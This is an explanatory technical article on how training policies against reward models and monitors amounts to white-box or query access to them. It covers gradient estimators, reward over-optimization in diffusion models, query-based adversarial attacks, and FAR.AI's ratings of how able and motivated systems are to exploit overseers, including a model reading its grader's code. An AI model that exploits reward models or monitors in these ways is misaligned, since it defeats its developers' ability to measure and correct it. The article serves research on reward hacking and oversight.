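# Whether optimizing policies effectively gain white-box access to their reward models and monitors

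## White-box access and how a policy is trained

Developers of AI systems often use one machine learning model to train another. The model being trained, called the policy, produces an output for each input, such as a picture for a prompt or an answer for a question. A second model, called the reward model, scores each output, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Since the score only approximates what the developers want, training can also push the policy toward outputs that the reward model scores too highly. How easily this happens depends in part on how much information about the reward model the training process uses.

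Training an image generator can use much more information from the reward model than training a chatbot usually does. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion to score well with a neural network that rates pictures for beauty from 1 to 10. Their method computes how the rating would change if each part of a picture changed slightly, then works backward through the steps that produced the picture to calculate how to adjust the generator's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). When a chatbot writes an answer, the reward model usually returns only a number, such as 0.7, which doesn't indicate which word to change. In the experiments in *Reward Under Attack* (2026), for example, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, writes solutions to competition mathematics problems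 and is trained only on a reward model's scores.

Security researchers make a similar distinction between attackers who can read a target system's internals and calculate how to fool it and those who can only submit inputs and look at the results. Training a policy also searches for whatever the target scores highly, though the policy isn't an attacker in the usual sense. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) argues that training one network to maximize another network's learned estimate of value rewards finding errors in that estimate, much as an attacker finds adversarial examples (inputs that make a model err). The paper concludes that learned reward functions need to withstand adversaries. How much the fragility of these functions matters for language models in practice is still disputed.

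### Kinds of access

White-box access means being able to read the target's weights or code, and so to compute its gradients if it has them. A gradient gives, for each number in the input, how fast the target's score changes as that number changes. Someone with only query access can submit outputs and see their scores, but can't see how the target computes them.

An attacker without white-box access to the target can sometimes use white-box access to a different model instead. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the attack on a surrogate, a model that imitates the target closely enough for the result to carry over. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites several papers showing that different models have partly overlapping boundaries between classes, which helps attacks transfer. A surrogate is more useful the more errors it shares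 with the target. NIST also describes attacks that estimate a target's gradients from its scores alone, so the difference between query access and white-box access is partly one of effort. With enough queries, an attacker can recover some of the information that the weights would have given directly.

The labels for these kinds of access are used inconsistently. Most security papers classify query access as "black-box". *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, calls it "gray box" and reserves "black box" for a system that has only general information about how its evaluators might work. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "grey-box" for a partial view of the internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an AI incident,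 uses the same term for access to a deployed system's logs and prompts but not its weights.

| Source | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Little or no knowledge of the system, perhaps with query access | Partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the parameters | Full knowledge, including training data and architecture |
| *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* | Designing inputs, submitting them, analyzing outputs | A limited view of the internals, such as activations | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune |
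| FAR.AI | High-level knowledge of possible evaluation techniques | Query access | Weights and source code |
| *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* | Inputs, outputs and observable behavior | Logs, prompts and tool-call records | Weights, training data and training configuration |

"Query access" is a safer term than a color label, because "gray" is used in four different senses. NIST's definition of white-box access is also broader than most, because it includes knowledge of the training data. Someone who knows what data a model was trained on but has never seen its weights therefore has a level of access between black-box and white-box.

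Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the owner of an unreleased system might be able to defend it against an attacker who gets only a few queries. A reward model lacks this protection during training because it has to score whatever the policy produces. In Clark and colleagues' comparison on the beauty rating, a reinforcement learning method (one that learns from scores by trial and error) used 50,000 reward queries to reach a score of 7.4.

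### Overseers and the KL penalty

A policy with weights θ produces output $y$ on input $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, and the reward model gives that output the score $r(x,y)$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments about outputs and train the reward model, a neural network, to predict them. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that anyone who has this network can differentiate it, which nobody can do directly with a human preference.

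A monitor is a model or classifier that checks the policy's outputs, reasoning or internal activations for unwanted behavior. "Overseer" covers reward models, judges and monitors. A monitor puts direct pressure on the policy only if its verdicts are used in training, for instance as a deduction from the reward. A monitor that isn't used in training still exerts indirect pressure if developers abandon a run or change its settings whenever the monitor raises an alarm, because the remaining runs are the ones it passed. FAR.AI compares this effect to researchers gradually overfitting to a test set.

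Most RLHF training adds a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. The algorithm then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right],$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *IR$^3$* (2026), on repairing models that have learned to exploit their rewards, uses a KL term in the same role, to keep the corrected policy close to the original. An answer whose probability has risen a million-fold carries a deduction of about 13.8β, since the natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8. Unless the reward model likes such an answer a great deal, the trade isn't worth it. FAR.AI gives the practical reason for the penalty: reward models for text still assign high scores to some gibberish, even after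 repeated rounds of retraining. So the penalty restricts how far the policy can profitably wander, without making the reward model any more accurate where the policy does go.

### Two ways to compute the training gradient

Leave the penalty aside. The training objective is then the average score,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right], \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x),$$

with the average running over inputs $x$ and over the policy's own random outputs $y$. To improve the policy, the algorithm needs the gradient of $J$ with respect to θ. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, derive several ways to get it, and two of them matter here.

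The score-function gradient starts by writing the average as a sum over possible outputs, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, r(x,y)$. The weights θ appear only in the probabilities, so the derivative acts on those and leaves $r$ alone. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the result is again an average over the policy's outputs:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

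"Score" in the name is the statistical term for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, not the reward model's score. The algorithm samples outputs, gets the reward for each, and shifts the policy toward the outputs with higher rewards. It needs gradients of the policy, which are already available, but only the number $r(x,y)$ from the reward model. Mohamed and colleagues describe the function being optimized as a black box to this estimator. The rewards could come from a physical simulator or a person just as well as from a neural network.

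The pathwise gradient requires more. Suppose the policy produces its output by a smooth calculation $y = g(\theta, x, z)$ from its weights, the input and some random noise $z$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\nabla_y r(x,y)\cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

Here $\nabla_y r$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to the output, which measures how the reward changes as each component of the output changes. Computing it requires access to the reward model's internals. For a 512 by 512 color image, this gradient has 786,432 entries, whereas the score-function method uses a single number. Both formulas treat $r$ as fixed. If the policy grades its own outputs, $r$ also depends on θ, which adds an extra term.

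When their conditions hold, the two estimators give the same gradient on average, but their variances differ. Mohamed and colleagues use a simple example in which the output is one number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the function is $(y-k)^2$. With μ = σ = 1 and k = −3, the true gradient with respect to μ is 8. Single-sample pathwise estimates have a variance of 4, while plain score-function estimates have a variance of 495. A standard way to reduce this variance is to subtract a baseline, so that the estimate depends on how much better than usual an output did. Using the average value as the baseline lowers the variance to 138, still far above 4. GRPO, the training algorithm in *Reward Under Attack*, does this by comparing each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt.

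The gap tends to widen with size, because the score-function estimate gets noisier as the output gains dimensions, while known bounds on the pathwise variance don't depend on the number of parameters. But the pathwise bound grows with the steepness of the function, and Mohamed and colleagues find that the pathwise estimate can be noisier than the score-function estimate for sharply peaked functions. If a reward model's score changes sharply with tiny changes in its input, its gradient may therefore not be very useful even when it is available.

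In the image case, Clark and colleagues report that their pathwise training raised the beauty rating more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning did. They remark that reinforcement learning on a differentiable reward "discards useful information". They compared the methods on only one scorer and one family of image models, so the factor of 200 may not hold in other settings.

The reward model for a chatbot is generally a neural network too, and the developers generally have its weights, but chatbots cannot easily be trained the same way because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from a fixed list. No smooth path leads from one token to another, so $\partial y/\partial\theta$ does not exist in the ordinary sense. The score-function gradient avoids this problem because it works for discrete outputs as well as continuous ones. Researchers are still looking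 for good ways around the obstacle, as the title of *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) indicates. In standard chatbot training, then, the developers have white-box access to the reward model, but the training algorithm does not use it.

Even pathwise training uses only part of what white-box access offers. It uses the reward model's gradients at the outputs the policy produces, and those gradients describe only how the reward changes near those outputs. An attacker with the weights could start a search anywhere. Score-function training is even more limited. If an absurd answer would earn a near-perfect score but the policy produces it only once in a billion tries, a run of a million samples will almost certainly not include it.

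### The training algorithm and the trained model

"The policy has access to its reward model" can mean that the training algorithm has access or that the policy itself does, and conflating the two causes much confusion. In the image case, the training algorithm computes $\nabla_y r$, uses it to update the generator's weights, and then discards it. The generator's only inputs are a prompt and some noise, so it never receives the reward model's weights or gradients. The updates can push it toward images that the reward model overrates even if it has no concept of a reward model.

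The trained model, rather than the algorithm that trains it, may have the access. A capable language model may have learned from its training data about reward models and how they tend to score, or it may find its grader's code among the files it is working on. It could use this knowledge when deciding what to write, even though the training algorithm gets only scores from the reward model. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) uses "white-box" in a similarly broad sense, for policies that observe another model's internal state in a setting where gradients cannot pass from rewards to actions.

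FAR.AI's essay argues that the adversary might in practice be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, which makes small repeated adjustments to a model's weights). When an overseer supplies the training signal, SGD in effect searches for ways to exploit the overseer, whether or not the resulting model ever does. FAR.AI's evidence that simple optimization can be enough comes from the game of Go, where a newly initialized adversary began to win decisively against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time. However, Go has an unambiguous winner, and the adversary could play an unlimited number of games. The result shows that strong systems can have weaknesses that take little training to find, but it doesn't show how common such weaknesses are in reward models for text.

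### Ability and incentive

The same essay separates a system's ability to exploit an overseer from its incentive to do so. It speaks of a "main system" and the "helper" models that train or check it; in the cases that matter here these are the policy and its overseers. Ability depends on the computing power available for finding an exploit and on the information available about the helper, from general knowledge up to full weights and code. Incentive is high where the helper's output is the thing that training maximizes. It can also arise, more weakly, where a model is aware that it faces checks and has long-term aims that depend on passing them. FAR.AI rates five families of alignment methods on both counts:

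| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

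Scalable oversight schemes, such as debate between models, aim to help people judge work they could not check unaided. Imitation learning trains a model to match demonstrations, so the model gains little by exploiting a flaw in a helper. Iterated distillation and amplification strengthens an imitation-trained model by letting it ask questions of copies of itself. The model is well placed to know its copies' weaknesses, so it is highly able to exploit them, but it has little incentive to do so because it does better by avoiding questions that would lead them into mistakes. Auditing tools examine a model without training it, so it cannot learn to exploit them by trial and error.

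FAR.AI calls the table subjective, and its ratings are not based on measurements. The table is mainly useful for showing that access alone does not determine risk. The only method rated "high" for ability ranks below two rated "medium", because little in its training rewards the exploit. The ratings are also too coarse for the present problem. Clark and colleagues' image generator and the language model in *Reward Under Attack* both belong in the top row with medium ability, although the image generator is trained using its reward model's gradient and the language model using only scores.

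A finer comparison requires knowing what information about the overseer enters training or the policy's input, whether the training algorithm or the trained model has that information, and what advantage it gives in practice over scores alone. The first two are often clear from the system's design. The last requires experiments, because a gradient may be too noisy to help, and a model that could describe its grader's weaknesses in detail may never act on them.

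## Image generators trained through the gradient of their reward model

Clark and colleagues experimented with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in stages. Each stage is a smooth calculation, so a training algorithm can follow the reward model's gradient backward through the stages and into the generator's weights. The algorithm therefore has literal white-box access to the reward model.

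### How the gradient reaches the weights

Generation starts from an array of random numbers, $x_T$. At each step $t$, counting down from $T$, a network with weights θ takes the current array $x_t$ and the prompt $c$ and predicts the noise in the array, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$. Removing that noise gives an estimate of the finished picture,

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\alpha_t},$$

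where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are preset numbers for how much picture and how much noise the array should contain at step $t$. Early estimates are blurry, so the sampler doesn't stop there. It mixes a smaller amount of the predicted noise back in,

$$x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t),$$

and repeats. Clark and colleagues used 50 steps and a sampler that adds no fresh randomness along the way. The prompt, the starting noise and the weights therefore determine the final image $x_0$ completely. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder network expands into pixels at the end.

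DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning) scores the finished image with the reward model, then backpropagates the gradient of that score through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights. The reward model's weights stay fixed.

Done naively, this takes about a terabyte of memory for Stable Diffusion, according to *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every step. The paper's method, AlignProp, reduces this to 15 gigabytes, which fits on one graphics processor, by using the same two techniques as DRaFT. It trains small add-on matrices called LoRA weights, about 800,000 numbers instead of 800 million, and it recomputes intermediate results when it needs them instead of storing them all.

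The methods differ mainly in how many denoising steps the gradient passes through. DRaFT can use all 50 steps or only the last K. AlignProp picks a random number of steps, up to 50, for each update. ReFL, an earlier method introduced in *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu et al., 2023), stops at a random step between 30 and 40 of a 40-step process, estimates the final image $\hat{x}_0$ directly from that point, scores it, and passes the gradient through that one step. Xu and colleagues chose this range because their reward model's scores reliably separated good images from bad ones only after about 30 steps.

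A longer path for the gradient does not always help. Clark and colleagues trained copies of Stable Diffusion on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a network trained on people's choices between pairs of images, and varied only the number of steps:

| Denoising steps the gradient passes through | Average HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.2695 |
| All 50 | 0.3033 |
| Last 30 | 0.3116 |
| Last 10 | 0.3431 |
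| Last 5 | 0.3500 |
| Last 1 | 0.3467 |

Clark and colleagues found that the gradient grows explosively as it passes through more steps. Beyond about 30 steps, it is also nearly perpendicular to the one-step gradient, so the two gradients push the weights in almost unrelated directions. Prabhudesai and colleagues got the opposite ordering with the same reward model, reported on a different scale: 2.91 with one step, 3.14 with ten and 3.30 with AlignProp's random number of steps. Xu and colleagues found training through only the final step unstable, although it worked well for Clark and colleagues. How much of the gradient is useful evidently depends on details of the set-up that these papers don't settle.

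### Comparison with an adversarial image

Suppose an attacker has the reward model's weights and wants one particular picture to score too highly. The attacker can change the picture directly, by repeated small steps of size η:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x r(x,c).$$

DRaFT leaves the individual picture alone and changes the weights, averaging over a batch of $N$ prompts and starting noises:

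$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_x r(x_i,c_i).$$

Both updates use the same gradient, $\nabla_x r$. The attacker can adjust every pixel independently and has to succeed on only one image. A generator can make only the changes its weights can express, and over many updates training favors changes that raise the score for many prompts. The generator is therefore likely to find recurring weaknesses, such as higher scores for saturated colors, more readily than a fluke that affects one photograph.

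Clark and colleagues also tested an intermediate method, DOODL, which keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the starting noise of a single image. In their implementation, generation was about 60 times slower than usual because DOODL repeats this search for each image. Fine-tuning does the search during training, after which the generator produces high-scoring images at normal speed.

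They then used DRaFT to attack a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet photos. The prompt was for a bear, a dog or a mouse, and the reward rose with the classifier's confidence that the image showed a cat. The trained generator kept the shape of the requested animal but gave it catlike textures. Earlier research had already found that such classifiers rely heavily on texture, so the generator had learned to exploit a general weakness of the classifier, in a way that people can see in the images. Clark and colleagues show only example images here, without a success rate, and the result doesn't rule out subtler changes alongside the visible ones.

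### Training cost and human ratings

The usual comparison is with DDPO (Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that needs only the image's score. It treats each denoising step as an action and makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. Clark and colleagues measured their factor of 200 on a set of 45 animal prompts. Prabhudesai and colleagues ran AlignProp and DDPO on the same four GPUs with the same batch size. AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, and DDPO took about 23 hours.

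After 100 epochs of training on the beauty rating, AlignProp also scored higher on images of animals that were not in the training prompts, averaging 8.71 against 6.82 for DDPO and 5.64 for the original Stable Diffusion. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* likewise describes gradient-based methods as clearly faster and often better in final performance. But final performance here usually means the score that training maximized, which is the least useful measure for detecting exploitation.

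Human ratings are more informative. Prabhudesai and colleagues collected 500 judgments for each question about models trained on HPSv2. Raters preferred the image quality of AlignProp over that of the original model in 79.2% of comparisons, and over that of DDPO in 82.4%. They also judged AlignProp's images more faithful to the prompt, by smaller margins. So much of the gain from following the gradient was real improvement, at least at that stage of training. The comparison with DDPO is weaker evidence, because the AlignProp model had changed a lot by the end of the 100 epochs, while DDPO had barely raised its HPSv2 score (from 2.86 to 2.93 on unseen prompts).

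### Signs of over-optimization

Over-optimization is training past the point where a higher score still goes with better outputs. When Clark and colleagues trained on the beauty rating, the images improved at first and then converged on very similar high-scoring pictures. When Prabhudesai and colleagues passed the gradient through every denoising step, the generator produced the same image for every prompt within two epochs. They introduced AlignProp's random cutoff to prevent this, and *Text2Stereo* (2025), which adapts AlignProp to make stereo images, gives the same reason for using the cutoff. Xu and colleagues mixed the generator's original training objective into ReFL to avoid what they call rapid overfitting.

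Clark and colleagues tried to stop the collapse by randomly switching off parts of the reward model that rated beauty during training. The images still converged, even at rates as high as 95%. An extra reward for differences between images increased variety, but it lowered the beauty score and could make the images overly stylized.

Clark and colleagues treat the collapse as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, dispute this with a short proof. For a given prompt, the average score of a generator's images can't exceed the score of the best image, so a generator free to choose any distribution maximizes its average by producing only that image. Switching off parts of the reward model doesn't prevent the collapse, because it defines a new reward with its own best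 image. If the reward also ignores the prompt, as the beauty rater does, the same image is best for every prompt.

The proof is convincing about the loss of diversity, which even a perfect reward model would cause. It doesn't show whether the surviving image is any good. Near-identical images are therefore weak evidence that training has found the reward model's errors, and better evidence has to come from the quality of the images or from a second judge. Clark and colleagues found evidence from image quality when they trained on the similarity between image and prompt as measured by CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. The similarity kept improving, but after many steps the pictures got worse.

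By a rough measure, the gains in their HPSv2 experiments carried over between prompt sets much better than between reward models. Their best variant, a one-step method that averages the gradient over extra noise samples, raised the HPSv2 score from 0.2695 to 0.3536. Training it on a different collection of prompts still raised the score to 0.3349, or 78% of the gain. Training it on another reward model, PickScore, raised the HPSv2 score to only 0.2870, or 21% of the gain.

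Not all of the missing 79% is exploitation, since two reward models trained on different people's choices can legitimately disagree about taste. The test can also miss exploitation, because HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned versions of OpenCLIP-H and may share some of its errors. An image that exploits a shared error would raise both scores and be counted as an improvement.

A KL penalty can limit the damage, but it needs careful tuning. Jena and colleagues found that a larger model, SDXL, produced good images at a penalty strength of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1. Testing each setting took a separate run of 32 hours of processor time. Clark and colleagues instead shrank the LoRA weights after training, which moves the generator part of the way back to its original state. In their tests of models trained on HPSv2 and judged by PickScore,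 this worked better than a KL penalty or early stopping.

### Over-optimization from scores alone

Image generators trained without the reward model's gradient over-optimize too. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) show this in *GARDO* with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and a reward for legible text. When asked for a storefront with a word on it, the trained generator produced noisy, unrealistic images with blurry backgrounds. They also used DDPO to train a tiny diffusion model on an artificial problem with several separate high-reward regions. With a weak KL penalty, the model collapsed onto few of these regions, and with a strong one, it failed to raise the reward.

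Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, list similar symptoms in generators trained by reinforcement learning, including repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns. They attribute these symptoms to giving every denoising step the same final score, although early steps have little to do with whether the finished picture is good. That may worsen the problem, but it can't be the whole cause, because gradient training also collapses even though it gives each step it reaches its own signal through the chain rule.

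There is a theoretical reason to expect policies trained with and without the reward model's gradients to end up similar. Jena and colleagues' proof concerns only the objective, so it applies however the algorithm estimates the objective's gradient. With a KL penalty, the ideal policy likewise depends only on the objective. By a standard result that He and colleagues use, this policy multiplies each image's probability under the reference model by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one, where $\tilde r$ is the image's score from the imperfect reward model and β is the penalty strength. Suppose the reference model produces two images equally often, and an error in the reward model makes one score 0.5 higher. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy produces the overrated image about 148 times as often as the other ($e^{5} \approx 148$), whether or not training uses the reward model's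 gradients.

### Whether the gradient changes what training finds

Real training runs stop long before they reach an ideal policy, so the result also depends on the path training takes. The pathwise and score-function gradients agree on average, so with small enough steps and enough samples, a run using either one would follow nearly the same path from the same starting point. In practice, the runs differ because of noise, shortcuts such as cutting off the gradient after a few denoising steps, and the amount of training a developer can run.

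Noise could matter a great deal if a reward model is extremely sensitive to one faint pattern of pixels. For an image made of $d$ numbers, a small random change typically moves the score by only $1/\sqrt{d}$ as much as an equally large change along the gradient, or about 1/887 as much for a 512 by 512 color image. Training on scores alone would have great difficulty finding such a pattern by chance, while the gradient gives its direction directly. The real gap is smaller than this calculation implies, because a generator's images vary in coherent ways, such as color and composition, and not pixel by pixel. Training on scores can easily find a reward model's preference for saturated colors, for example, if some of the generator's images are already more saturated than others.

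Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, come close to a direct test. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with AlignProp and with DDPO on the same reward models, then plotted the score each method was maximizing against the score from a reward model it had not trained on. By this measure, a method over-optimizes if the second score falls or lags as the first rises. Comparing methods at the same training score removes much of the effect of speed, which Prabhudesai and colleagues could not do because they compared methods at equal epochs.

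Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is somewhat less prone to over-optimization but learns more slowly. Their sample images suggest that the difference is one of degree, since at a matched beauty rating of about 7, both AlignProp and DDPO produced pictures with heavily uniform styles, backgrounds and sunlight. When they made DDPO update its weights 100 times per epoch instead of twice, it learned faster and over-optimized more, although it still received only scores.

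Part of the apparent danger of gradient access may come from how aggressively the algorithm updates the weights. Zhang and colleagues' experiment can't fully separate these two effects, because AlignProp and DDPO also differ in how they sample images and how often they update, and AlignProp cuts the gradient off at random points. Zhang and colleagues were also testing a third method of their own against both. A controlled comparison would hold the generator, sampler and update schedule fixed, vary only the gradient estimator, and judge the images at equal scores and equal distance from the original model. Neither their experiment nor the speed comparisons by Clark and colleagues and by Prabhudesai and colleagues did this.

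The evidence indicates that gradient access makes training much faster, and that the broad failures it leads to, such as lost diversity and exaggerated style, also appear when training uses scores alone. It is still unknown whether training with gradient access also finds subtle flaws that score-only training would miss. The difference in speed matters in practice because a developer with a fixed computing budget may over-optimize with gradients but run out of computing time before doing so with scores alone.

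### Learned value functions and rewards for tokens

An algorithm can also climb the gradient of a model that it has trained to predict the reward. In robot control, for example, the reward often comes from a simulator or the physical world and has no gradient to follow. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. In the version known as deterministic policy gradient, the policy μ with weights θ then changes its actions in whatever direction the critic's estimate rises:

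$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mu_\theta(s)\right].$$

The critic is a surrogate for the real reward, and the algorithm has white-box access only to the surrogate. If the critic overrates an action, the policy moves toward it. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed that in simulated robot tasks, critics' estimates rose above the rewards the policies actually earned. The error can compound because the critic learns partly from its own estimates of the policy's next actions. The paper's remedy, an algorithm called TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. It also adds noise to the actions used in the critics' training targets, which reduces the effect of narrow, mistaken peaks in the estimate.

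A critic can learn from its errors during training, unlike the reward models in DRaFT and AlignProp. When the policy takes an action that the critic overrates, the environment returns a lower reward than the critic predicted, and the critic can adjust. The image reward models stay fixed, so nothing corrects them when the generator finds an error. Clark and colleagues also tried a critic for image generation, adapting the reward model to predict the final score from a half-finished image. It beat the version of DRaFT that passes gradients through all 50 denoising steps but not the versions with a shorter gradient path, partly because its predictions were poor early in denoising. At best, this critic could learn to match the reward model, including its mistakes.

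For text, *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses gradients in a more restricted way. It uses the gradients of a language model judge to distribute the reward for an answer over the answer's tokens, so the policy's update receives one number per token instead of one for the whole answer. A 500-token answer gets 500 numbers, while the judge's full gradient would have about two million if the judge represents each token with 4,096 numbers. The token rewards give some indication of which parts of the answer the judge's score depended on, but they don't specify which other words would have scored higher, so the policy still has to find those by sampling.

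## Language models scored by a separate reward model

When developers train a chatbot with RLHF, the reward model is usually a separate network with fixed weights, and the training algorithm receives one score for each finished answer. The algorithm therefore has only query access, even if the reward model's weights are stored on the same machine. Query access is weaker than white-box access, but attackers have achieved a lot with it, using the same gradient-estimation formula that developers use to train chatbots.

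### The formula that query attacks use

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, attacked image classifiers without seeing their weights. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to give a high probability $F$ to the wrong class for an image $m$. The attacker makes $n$ noisy copies of the image, submits each one, and averages the noise patterns, weighting each by the probability that came back:

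$$\nabla_m\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[F(y)\,\nabla_m\log\pi(y|m)\right] \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,F(m+\sigma\delta_i).$$

Here π is a normal distribution centered on the image, σ is its width, and $\delta_i$ is the noise in copy $i$. Replacing $F$ with the reward and $m$ with the policy's weights turns the middle expression into the score-function gradient. Ilyas and colleagues derive the expression in the same way, by differentiating the probabilities instead of $F$.

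The attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries. Each photograph was assigned a random wrong class as the target, and there was a tight limit on how far any pixel could change. In a harder version, the attacker saw only the name of the top class, without its probability. The attack still worked on 90 of 100 photographs, but the median rose to 2.7 million queries, more than 200 times as many.

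Training is more constrained than such an attack in two ways. A policy can only try answers it is fairly likely to write, and its updates, like an image generator's, have to work across many prompts. But training gets its queries free, while an attacker often pays for them. Ilyas and colleagues put the price of a million queries to one commercial service at $2,400.

### A toy comparison of scores and gradients

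A simple example shows how many scores it takes to match one gradient. Let the output $y$ be a vector of $d = 1000$ numbers and the reward be $r(y) = w\cdot y$, where $w$ is a fixed unit vector that the training algorithm isn't given. The policy produces $y = \mu + \sigma z$, where $z$ is standard normal noise, and training adjusts $\mu$. The gradient of the average reward with respect to $\mu$ is $w$, so one backward pass through the reward model gives the exact direction that increases the average reward fastest.

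An algorithm with scores alone samples $n$ outputs, subtracts the mean reward $w\cdot\mu$ from each score, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r(y_i)-w\cdot\mu\right)z_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot z_i)\,z_i.$$

Along $w$, this averages to 1. In each of the 999 perpendicular directions it averages to 0, but with leftover noise of variance $1/n$. The noise in all those directions adds up to a length of about $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and $w$ is about

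$$\cos(\hat g, w) \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d}}.$$

| Scored samples | Cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 |
| 9,000 | 0.95 |

A cosine of 0.10 is more useful than it looks because small steps accumulate. The sum of a hundred updates with ten samples each is about as well aligned with the true gradient as a single estimate from a thousand samples. Ilyas and colleagues attacked a classifier that takes images of about 268,000 numbers. By the toy formula, spending 11,550 queries on a single estimate would give a cosine of only 0.20, yet the attack nearly always succeeded.

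The score-function gradient also uses scores inefficiently. The toy reward is linear, so an algorithm designed for linear rewards could solve for $w$ exactly from 1,000 scored outputs. The score-function gradient needs more samples because it makes no assumption about the reward's shape, which also lets it work for any reward.

### Where text differs from the toy

The toy example exaggerates how useful a gradient would be for text, because text can't be changed in small steps from one word toward another. An algorithm with the reward model's gradient would still have to use it to guess which whole-word replacement would raise the score, then check by scoring the new text.

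The toy also searches more widely than a language model does. Its noise covers all 1,000 directions in every sample, whereas a language model puts most of its probability on a small share of possible answers and rarely gets a score for the rest.

Better gradient estimates would not remove this limit. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified policy trained with the exact gradient of the average reward, which counts every possible output, including those never sampled. Each output's contribution is still multiplied by its probability, so if the reward model misjudges only outputs that are rare enough at the start, training goes almost exactly as it would with correct scores.

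"Rare enough" is a demanding condition, however. To keep the two runs within a distance ε of each other until time $T$, the misjudged outputs must together start with a probability below

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

where Δ is the largest scoring error and $B$ measures the size of the features that the policy uses to represent outputs. With $B = 1$, each extra unit of training time shrinks the permitted probability by a factor of about 22,000. The guarantee therefore says little about long runs, in which a rare exploit can become common by stages if every step toward it raises the score.

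Shang and colleagues also show that some reward model errors help. A policy can get stuck for a long time on mediocre answers that it already writes often, and a reward model that scores those answers too low pushes it past them. How much an error matters depends on the initial policy as well as the reward model.

### How much information a score carries

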